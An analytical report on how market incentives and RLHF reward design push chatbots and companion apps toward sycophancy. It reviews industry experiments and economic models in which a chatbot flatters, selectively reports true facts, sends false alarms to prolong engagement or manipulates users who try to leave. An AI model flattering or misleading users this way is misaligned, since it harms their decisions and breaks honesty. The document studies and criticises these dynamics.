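# How market pressure leads AI and robot makers to design products that please their owners

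## How the wish to sell becomes a design decision

Chatbots, companion apps and social robots are consumer products, and the companies that make them decide how they behave. A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character rather than as a tool. A social robot has a body and interacts with people through expression, voice, touch or apparent feeling. Companies earn more when customers like their products, come back and keep paying, so they have a reason to build in whatever has this effect. That includes accuracy and usefulness, but may also include praise and easy agreement.

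Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Social sycophancy affirms a person's actions and self-image rather than a factual claim. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish sycophancy from hallucination and empathy, with which it is often confused. A hallucination has no basis in reality or in the available data, whereas a sycophantic reply can be entirely accurate and still be slanted to please the user. Empathy means understanding someone's situation and responding to their feelings, which does not require endorsing their plans. Du and colleagues also point out that human flatterers act from self-interest, whereas a language model's agreeableness comes from its training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. Most of the people who make those choices work for companies with products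 to sell.

### From revenue to a number

Revenue is a poor guide for day-to-day design because it arrives late and has many causes. Product teams therefore pick a number that changes sooner and that they believe tracks revenue. This number is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the company wants. Once people start optimising for it, they can improve the number without bringing the company closer to its real aim.

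The proxy a company picks depends a good deal on how it gets paid. A company funded by advertising earns more when people see more ads, so it favours engagement, measured by messages sent, time spent or days active. A subscription business needs customers to renew each month, so it favours retention, the share of users who come back or keep paying. The maker of a product sold once, such as a simple robot toy, is paid at the checkout and has most reason to care about the demonstration video, the first week at home and the reviews. The maker of a robot with a monthly service fee needs it to appeal to buyers immediately and still matter to the household a year later.

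Two leading chatbot companies have publicly taken different positions on advertising. Anthropic keeps ads out of its chatbot. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with the chatbot and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument suits its commercial position, though it can still be right. OpenAI decided to introduce ads. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that they would not influence answers and said that the company does not optimise for time spent. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), also from OpenAI, the trial began in the United States in February 2026 on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription, and by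 August it had reached countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. The more expensive subscriptions carry no ads.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists three things the company measures: whether people leave having done what they came for, whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and whether they subscribe for the long term. The first is close to what a customer would want. The second is ambiguous, since people return to a good doctor and also to a slot machine. A subscription still gives the company a commercial reason to please users, but the product has to keep pleasing them for months rather than minutes.

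XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is an older example of how a metric can lead to a personality. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring its success by the expected number of conversation turns per session, and reported an average of 23. They wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it. To choose a persona for the Chinese messaging service WeChat, the team examined the conversations of millions of people and labelled users as "desired" or not, partly by whether they swore or bullied. Most of the desired users were young women, so the designers wrote XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

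### What the number leaves out

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what it thinks of her plan to leave her job and put her savings into a shop that sells only hand-knitted dog coats. The plan is weak because rent alone would use up the expected income from sales. Success here might mean four different things.

- **Approval** is what she signals about the reply at the time. If the chatbot calls the idea inspired, she may well press the thumbs-up button.
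- **Engagement** is how much she uses the product. Perhaps she sends forty more messages that evening about shop names and colours.
- **Satisfaction** is her overall verdict on the product after using it for a while, the sort of thing a survey asks about at the end of the month.
- **Interests** are what is good for her by her own considered judgement or by later outcomes, whether or not it pleases her now. Here that probably means keeping the savings, or finding a cheaper way to test the idea.

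The measures need not conflict. A frank reply that shows her the rent problem and suggests a market stall might earn a thumbs-up, a long and useful conversation and a renewed subscription. OpenAI asks for roughly that reply in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism of their ideas, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes it. But the company can see approval and engagement in its logs within minutes, while satisfaction takes weeks to measure, and it may never learn what happened to the savings.

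### From the number to the behaviour

Designers build in some pleasing behaviour deliberately, as in XiaoIce's case, but some is a by-product. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study on chatbots and mental health, treats human-like cues and warm tone as deliberate choices, and sycophantic replies as something that may emerge from training without anyone intending it. The study holds companies answerable for both, because both are foreseeable.

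The by-product comes mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into a product. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to build a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a one-point lead about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training then repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

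1. The system takes a prompt, such as the message about dog coats.
2. The language model writes one or more candidate replies.
3. The reward model scores each candidate. Often several scores go into a weighted mix, for example one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for how much users will like the reply. The result is the reward signal, the number that training pushes upwards.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

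OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, describes the same loop and adds that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape the model's behaviour. If people prefer flattering replies even slightly more often than the facts justify, the loop makes such replies more common, even if nobody instructs the model to flatter.

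Before a release, companies usually run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Companies can therefore use the same kind of user feedback twice, first as a reward during training and then to decide whether to release the product.

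Meta has documented each step from goal to product for the artificial characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as more engagement, in breadth (how regularly users engage during the test week) and in depth (how much they do if they engage at all). Paid annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Meta trained reward models on the rankings and tested each new version against the old one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of traffic on each side. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

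Over fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. Many users would call that an improvement. It is hard to say how much of the engagement came from tone, because the team made other changes too. Letting the characters send pictures unprompted, for example, helped raise breadth by a further 2.1 per cent. The published measures cover engagement, safety, how well the model follows character instructions and how it performs on standard tests of ability, but not how users fared.

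Nie and colleagues also found in their own data that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments cluster, so a model that learned from thumbs-up would learn to flatter. The team kept that signal out of direct reinforcement learning and used it only to help choose training examples. Engineers who care only about long-run engagement thus have some reason to resist flattery, at least the crude kind.

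Giving a product memory is another design decision that can make it more agreeable. A product that remembers a user's hopes and opinions can give better advice, but it also has more of the user's views to agree with. OpenAI reports that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### How much weight on being liked?

An invented example makes the role of the weights exact. Say the chatbot has two candidate replies to the dog-coat plan. The honest one scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on user liking. The flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on liking. Let *w* be the share of the total reward that depends on liking, so that quality gets the remaining 1 − *w*. Then:

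- honest reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two are equal when 0.2 = 0.6*w*, that is, at *w* = 1/3.

| Weight on liking | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | honest |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | neither |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | flattering |

The flattering reply ties with the honest one when liking has one third of the weight and quality still has two thirds. This threshold is the honest reply's lead in quality (0.2) divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead in liking (0.4). Flattery therefore wins most easily when the reward model gives good and bad advice nearly the same quality score. If the quality gap were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the replies would tie with a weight of only one ninth on liking.

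Companies rarely publish their real weights, but Meta has published one set. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and added a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance that a user would answer with a heart, the "Love" reaction. (They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the arithmetic above does not apply directly.) They chose hearts partly for a commercial reason. New users of Meta's assistant had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week when their share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher.

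In a live A/B test, the middle version drew 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version without the extra reward, and the strongest drew 28 per cent more. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores slipped in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and when the optimisation went too far, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues judged the middle version a healthy balance. Hearts are a very sparse signal to optimise for, since only about one message in a thousand receives one.

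### Two expectations

On one view, customers reward flattery. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their rating of the machine even when they knew the praise was insincere. If that holds in the market, a company that trains its product to be frank loses users to one that does not. *The Problem With AI Flattering Us* (Huffington, 2026) presents a popular version of this view, describing a "perpetual motion flattery machine" in which people seek agreement and companies' training methods supply it.

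The opposing view is that customers abandon products that mislead them, so honesty is profitable. OpenAI makes this argument about ChatGPT, saying that people will subscribe if it genuinely helps them. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues on the XiaoIce team argued that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current chat but drives users away later, so they averaged their metric over one to six months. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* had learned that companion chatbots manipulate people who try to say goodbye, and was drifting away from them for that reason.

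I expect the answer to vary by product, depending largely on whether and when the customer discovers a mistake. Someone given the wrong train time by a chatbot will find out the same day, but the woman with the dog coats may lose her savings two years later and blame the landlord. Training tends to favour quick signals anyway. Han and colleagues could predict very well from the text of a reply whether users would give it a heart, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

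### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show what would happen if, for example, customers could not tell good advice from bad, but not whether real customers can. Training experiments change only the reward, which is the cleanest way to learn what a given reward does to a model, but they don't show whether any company uses that reward. Company records fill part of this gap, but most of what is available is what companies chose to publish. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that outsiders still need companies to answer, including whether a firm has run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour, how these affected paid sign-ups, and whether executives' pay depends on daily messages per user.

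A/B tests have their own weakness, even when the results are public. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change what they ask as they get used to a model. The average score can then rise because people have moved to requests the model handles well, even if none of its answers have improved. Novelty can also distort a short test, and a real improvement may not show in the results until users discover it.

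Audits of products, including robots and toys, show what a product does under test conditions, but usually not why its maker built it that way. Randomised trials can show that flattery changes users' trust or judgement, though most trials are short and participants seldom spend their own money. Records of real conversations cover actual customers over longer periods but provide weaker evidence about cause. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the people who had the longest sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, came back for fewer of them. Long chats may have tired these users, or people who like one long chat may differ from those who visit often. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but a complaint is one side's account until a court has tested it.

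## What models of competition and persuasion predict

The usual reason to expect honest products is that if one company's chatbot misleads people, a rival can offer a better one and take its customers. This works only if customers can tell which product serves them better, can switch easily, and find out when advice turns out badly. Several papers model mathematically what happens when only some of these conditions hold. Most of the users in these models reason better than real people, but some of them still get a bad deal.

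### One chatbot and no rivals

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, model an emotional-support chatbot whose developer gains whenever the user keeps talking. The user either needs support or is fine. She doesn't know which, but initially puts the probability that she needs support at *p*. The model assumes that the chatbot does know. It sends her one of two messages, "you are in a bad state" or "you are in a good state", and she then continues or stops. Her payoff is 1 − *x* if she continues and needs support, *x* if she stops and is fine, and zero otherwise. She therefore continues only if she thinks the probability that she needs support is at least *x*, so a high *x* describes a sceptical user.

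If *p* is above *x*, she talks to the chatbot anyway and the developer has nothing to gain by misleading her. Suppose instead that she would otherwise stay away. The developer decides in advance how often the chatbot will send each message in each state, and the user knows these rates. This set-up comes from Bayesian persuasion, a framework that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. "Bayesian" means that the user updates her beliefs according to the rules of probability.

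Knowing the rates does not stop her from being misled. The developer does best with a chatbot that always alerts the people who need support and also alerts some who are fine. The share of fine users who get the false message is

*p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*).

If *p* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.15/0.35, or about 43 per cent. Out of 100 users, 30 need support and all of them are told so. Of the 70 who are fine, 30 are told the same thing. A user who gets the message therefore knows it has an even chance of being true, which is just enough to keep her talking. With any more false alarms, she would ignore all the messages. Engagement rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

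Her expected payoff is 0.35, with 0.3 × 0.5 from the cases where she rightly continues and 0.4 × 0.5 from those where she rightly stops. Without the chatbot she would always stop and would be right 70 per cent of the time, which also gives 0.35. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can raise engagement without making the user worse off. They report no case in which she loses, though they warn that trust may erode if people discover the deception.

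I think this conclusion is too favorable to the chatbot because of the comparison it relies on. The paper treats a truthful chatbot like a silent one, as if the user would never engage with either. Under the paper's own payoffs, a truthful chatbot would lead the 30 people who need support to continue and the other 70 to stop, for a payoff of 0.50. The misleading policy removes the whole benefit of accurate information. If the user doesn't know the rates and believes whatever she reads, the developer can alert everybody, which leaves her worse off than with no chatbot.

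| Chatbot's policy (*p* = 0.3, *x* = 0.5) | Users who engage | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 0.35 |
| Tells the truth | 30% | 0.50 |
| Misleads as often as an informed user will tolerate | 60% | 0.35 |
| Alerts everybody, and they believe it | 100% | 0.15 |

If users are more sceptical, so that the threshold *x* rises to 0.75, the share of fine users who get a false alarm falls from 43 to 14 per cent. People who already half suspect that something is wrong fare worst. With *p* = 0.45 and *x* back at 0.5, the share is 82 per cent.

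Self-knowledge also reduces false alarms. Pahuja and colleagues extend the model to a user whose own sense of how she is doing is right with probability α. The chatbot now has to convince even users who feel fine, so the false-alarm rate is multiplied by (1 − α)/α. If her own sense is right 70 per cent of the time, the rate in the main example drops from 43 to 18 per cent. By my arithmetic, about 43 per cent of all users then engage and the expected payoff rises to 0.44. The paper's formulas give 26 per cent and an unchanged 0.35, but these can't be right, since the 30 per cent of users who need support all get the message and continue.

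A company that wants engagement may gain as much from telling a contented person that she is in a bad way as from praising her. But the same arithmetic also applies to praise, as with the woman who wants to put her savings into dog coats. Suppose her plan has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and she will keep working on it with the chatbot only if she thinks that chance is at least 50 per cent. A company that profits from her messages would do best to endorse every sound plan of this kind and 43 per cent of the unsound ones, because an endorsed plan would then have a 50 per cent chance of being sound.

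### What a rival changes

If the user in the first example had a second chatbot to choose from and could see how often each one misleads, she would pick the more truthful one. Each company would then have a reason to mislead slightly less often than the other, as shops undercut each other's prices, until neither misled at all. Between them they would keep the 30 per cent of users who need support and lose the other 30 per cent, whom a single seller could have kept talking. So companies that want only engagement can still end up honest. This is my extension of the model, not a result in the paper, and it depends entirely on the user seeing the rates.

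*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which sellers care about what the user ends up doing. Its example is a doctor who consults diagnostic chatbots made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. None of the chatbots is fully aligned with her, meaning none has exactly her goals.

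The main assumption concerns the whole set of sellers. Write *u* for the doctor's payoff from an action in a given situation, and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on for the sellers' payoffs from the same action. There must be weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every situation. In words, some weighted average of the sellers' interests comes within a small error ε of the user's. Nobody has to know the weights. They only have to exist, and this becomes easier as sellers with different biases enter the market.

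A made-up case shows why this helps. Drugs A and B each suit half the patients, and the doctor can't tell which patients need which drug. She scores 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each manufacturer's score is hers plus 0.5 when she prescribes its drug and minus 0.5 when she prescribes the other. The two biases cancel, so the average of the manufacturers' scores equals the doctor's.

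Suppose she uses A's chatbot, which recommends drug A to everybody. She averages 0.5, manufacturer A gets 1 and manufacturer B gets 0. If B offers an accurate chatbot, she switches to it and averages 1. Each drug then gets half the prescriptions, so both manufacturers get 1 as well. B gains a point by being honest, so the original arrangement could not have lasted.

The general proof has the same steps:

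1. Assume the market has settled, so that no seller can gain by changing its product while the others keep theirs. (Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.)
2. Suppose the user is doing clearly worse than she would with a fully aligned chatbot.
3. Any seller could then offer the product that a fully aligned seller would offer, and she would choose it.
4. Her payoff would rise, and since it is nearly a weighted average of the sellers' payoffs, at least one seller's payoff would rise too.
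5. That seller would have changed its product already, which contradicts the first step.

The user therefore gets at least what a fully aligned chatbot would give her, minus 2ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, she loses at most 0.10. This version of the theorem covers a user who compares the products and then uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults all the products before each decision, but they have to assume more, for example that a fully aligned chatbot could tell her which action is best.

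A variety of biases is not enough unless the sellers also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her interests are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' interests. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent client as innocent, and half the guilty ones as innocent too. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without a hearing. With full information she would average 2, and by the theorem she also gets 2 when the lawyers take each other into account.

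The assumption about the mix of sellers has some support, though only from rather artificial tests, none of which involved companies with something to sell. In one, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect imitations. The best weighted mix of these had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single imitation. With real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 75 per cent. A plain average did poorly, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets with up to six sellers, adding a second seller noticeably improved the user's outcome in most cases.

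The assumption fails when all the sellers share a preference that the user doesn't. If every company prefers longer conversations, any weighted average of their interests includes that preference. The theorem also assumes that a seller's payoff depends on the user's final action even if she consulted someone else. That fits a drug manufacturer, but a companion-app company earns money only from its own users, so the undercutting story better predicts its behaviour.

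### One product for everyone or one for each user

The doctor could stand for many users, but only if they all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) let users want different things and ask whether companies that tailor a chatbot to each user treat people better than companies that must offer everyone the same one. Their theorem suggests that tailoring makes exploitation harder when companies compete, though it can make exploitation easier when there is only one company.

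In one example, two users, Ann and Ben, each try to pick the right option out of 100 or give up. A correct pick is worth 1, and giving up is worth 0.02, which is more than the average of 0.01 from guessing. Two companies know the answer. The first earns 1/3 if Ann gets it right and 2/3 if Ben gives up. The second earns 1/3 if Ben gets it right and 2/3 if Ann gives up.

If each company has to offer the same chatbot to both users, it can't inform one without informing the other. Each company earns 2/3 by staying silent and only 1/3 by revealing the answer, so both stay silent, and Ann and Ben get 0.02 instead of 1. With tailored chatbots, the first company can tell only Ann and the second can tell only Ben, and each has a reason to do so whatever the other does. Both users then get the right answer, and both companies earn 1/3, less than if they had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare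 this with a known result that being able to charge each customer differently can lead competing firms into a price war.

Under the general theorem, if companies tailor their chatbots to each user, every user does nearly as well as she would with a fully aligned chatbot that knows everything the relevant companies collectively know. The theorem holds when each company's interests split into separate parts for separate users, and each user's interests are close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. Newcomers with unusual preferences don't weaken this guarantee for existing users, but if everyone gets the same chatbot, a newcomer can worsen outcomes in a market that worked well before.

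A one-size-fits-all market can still serve everyone if each company's interests are a mix of its users' interests and, for instance, the chatbot can reveal everything it knows. Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against American opinion surveys, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. The errors for the stricter condition were 30 to 40 per cent larger than for the other. The researchers measured average errors, while the theorems require a limit on the worst-case error, so a good fit is encouraging but doesn't establish that the guarantee applies.

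The theorem is encouraging for assistants that remember their users, but it has a major limitation. An assistant can use what it remembers about Ann to flatter her as well as to give her good advice, and competition makes that memory work to her benefit only if she chooses the product that actually serves her better.

### When people use what they don't want

People don't always choose what they themselves think is better for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guest loves chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a platform that tries to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it observes only what they do.

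Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves on to the next without thinking. The reflective one decides whether to continue only when the impulsive one is not interested. It also decides whether to open the app, and it knows about the impulsive one. They treat the reflective one's preferences as what the person really wants.

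An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the usual measures. Each item is worth 2 to the reflective self while she still wants more, and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, so each wanted item is a net gain of 1. After each item there is an 80 per cent chance that she still wants another, which makes an average of five wanted items per visit. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, so each is a net loss of 1. An item's pull, *r*, is the chance that it hooks the impulsive self. On average, she sits through *r*/(1 − *r*) unwanted items before she leaves.

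| Pull of the content | Items per visit | Net benefit of a visit | Does she open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | yes |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 0.9 | 14, if she opened it | −4 | no |

As the pull grows, visits lengthen from five items to nine, while their value to her drops from 5 to 1. When the pull rises just above 0.83, she stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quitting "cold turkey" and note that the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. If the platform instead improved its content so that she wanted nine items and had no trouble stopping, a nine-item visit would be worth 9 to her. An A/B test that measures only session length would score the stronger pull and the better content the same.

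Retention is not a much better guide here. The user comes back every time until the pull crosses the threshold, even though each visit is worth less than the last. The same doubt applies to the engagement gains of Meta's chatbot characters, which may have become better company or harder to leave.

For some kinds of content, more engagement does mean happier users, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore it. They suggest combining behavioural models with even small amounts of other data to find out which kind a platform has. Their work is about streams of posts and videos, whereas a chatbot's user writes part of the conversation. Still, a chatbot reply that ends with a tempting question could keep a user engaged much as an autoplaying video does.

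This model assumes that the user knows how strongly the app will pull her in when she opens it. A user who underestimated that pull would keep opening the app after it stopped benefiting her, so the platform would not get even the late warning that her leaving would have given.

### How selected agreement leads a careful user astray

In long conversations the user's own beliefs can change, and with them her idea of what a good answer looks like. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate people who grow steadily more confident in something false while they talk to an agreeable chatbot. Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and she starts out undecided at 50 per cent. Each round goes as follows:

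1. She voices an opinion drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
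4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophe if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with a fully sycophantic one, because the user grew more confident in whichever opinion she voiced first. Even 10 per cent of sycophantic replies raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than the sycophantic one.

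Banning falsehoods helps, but not enough. Suppose the chatbot may report only true evidence but can choose which of the two pieces to mention. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time. The selective one can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces supports her, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. When she says that vaccines are safe, it can support her 84 per cent of the time. Most of what she hears therefore backs whatever she has just said. If she doesn't realise that the chatbot is selecting its facts, she needs to hear only twelve more facts for the false side than for the true side to go from 50 to 99 per cent confidence in the false claim.

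The simulated user reasons flawlessly, but she goes wrong because she assumes the chatbot's facts are a random sample of the evidence. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulate a user who has heard that chatbots can be sycophantic. This user doesn't know how sycophantic her chatbot is, so she estimates that from its replies while she works out the truth about vaccines.

The warning sharply cuts the rate of catastrophes. It works best against heavy flattery, because the user soon notices when a chatbot agrees with everything. Moderate flattery is harder to spot, since some of the replies are informative and a run of agreement might be honest. When the chatbot could make things up, the warned user still did significantly worse than with an impartial one at sycophancy levels from 10 to 50 per cent. Selected truths were harder for her to detect than inventions, and they kept the risk above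 the impartial level at sycophancy levels of 20 per cent and higher. The warning can also stop her from learning the truth, because once she concludes that the chatbot is unreliable, she discounts what it tells her and her confidence may stay near 50 per cent.

Probability theory limits how often a chatbot can mislead a user who has been warned about sycophancy. If she starts at even odds and has the right model of the chatbot, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results for warned users, and the large effects occur in users who suspect nothing. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter at scale, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

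The simulated users never ask a doctor, read a newspaper or give up after ten rounds, any of which would probably make a spiral less likely. But few real users update their beliefs nearly as carefully as the simulated ones do.

### Can users judge, leave and learn?

Collina and colleagues assume in both papers that the user can work out how much each chatbot would help her across all her tasks, and then picks the best. They have in mind a buyer such as an employer who tries several products before signing a contract. A hospital could roughly do this by testing each chatbot on old cases with known diagnoses. The woman with the dog coats has only one plan, and no known answer to check the chatbot's opinion against. She also can't tell how often a chatbot endorses bad plans, because she only sees what it said about hers. An outside tester could measure and publish that rate for each chatbot,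 which would let her compare them.

If she chooses by how much she likes the replies, competition still works, but it gives her more of what she likes. If she likes praise for her plan, a company that switched to honest replies would lose her, even if its advice were much better. Recognising the flattery may not change her choice. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and accepted it, or even thought it desirable.

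These models assume that users lose nothing by switching products. In practice, a user who leaves may lose her saved history and have to explain herself again, and with a companion app she may also lose a character she is fond of. Suppose leaving lowers her payoff by 0.2. Her current product can then be worse than a rival by up to 0.2 without losing her. Personalisation lets rivals compete for each user separately, but it also means she gives up more by leaving the longer she stays, because the product becomes better adapted to her.

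The models leave out learning from outcomes almost entirely. The user in Pahuja and colleagues' model already knows how often the chatbot misleads, and the user who talks about vaccines gets no evidence from outside the conversation. Users could learn quickly where the truth comes out. In the example with 43 per cent false alarms, half of all alarms are false, so a user who could check each one afterwards would catch the first false alarm by about the second message. The woman with the dog coats can't check the advice repeatedly like this, and one failed shop wouldn't prove that it was bad.

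## What a language model learns when it is rewarded for approval, engagement or sales

People who rate chatbot replies judge advice without finding out how it turns out. If they sometimes mistake agreement for quality, training can teach the model to agree with users habitually. Researchers have tested this by training a model on a chosen reward, or by using the reward to pick among the model's replies, and comparing the result with the original. The rewards range from the approval of paid raters, which is only indirectly tied to a company's income, to the choices of simulated shoppers.

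### What paid raters reward

Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2, its 2023 chatbot, partly on human comparisons of pairs of replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analysed 15,000 such pairs in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's own beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with everything else equal.

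Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the raters chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so these raters favoured agreement only slightly.

The bias towards agreement mattered more when the truth was hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had the Claude 2 reward model score different replies to a user who believed one of them. A convincing reply that agreed with the user outscored a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This was partly because a bare correction offers little, and a correction that also explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing reply. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing reply still beat the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected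 the agreeing replies for high scores, generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that scored highest.

Human raters who compared the same kinds of reply also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging someone else's conversation.

Using this reward model had mixed effects on Claude's sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise a text because the user liked it, and to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, both the mistake about the poet and agreement with a wrong answer suggested by the user became less common.

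### How training enlarges a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. An idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) multiplies the probability of each possible reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly the training favours higher rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

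Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction. Training with β = 1 raises that share to 0.2*e* / (0.2*e* + 0.8), or about 40 per cent. If corrections earn the extra point instead, the same training reduces agreement.

| Agreement before training | The reward favours | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 2 |
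|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | agreement by one point | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | correction by one point | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | agreement by one point | 3% | 7% |

The model in the last row starts with high confidence in the correct answer. It rarely produces a reply that agrees with the user, so training has few such replies to reinforce.

Real rewards vary from reply to reply, and a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that corrections always score 1, while nine out of ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which flatters brilliantly, scores 4. Corrections then have the higher average, 1 against 0.4. Gentle training (β = 0.1) lowers the share of agreeing replies from 20 to 19 per cent, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 37 per cent because the brilliant flattery becomes much more common. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall early in training and rise later,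 with no change to the reward.

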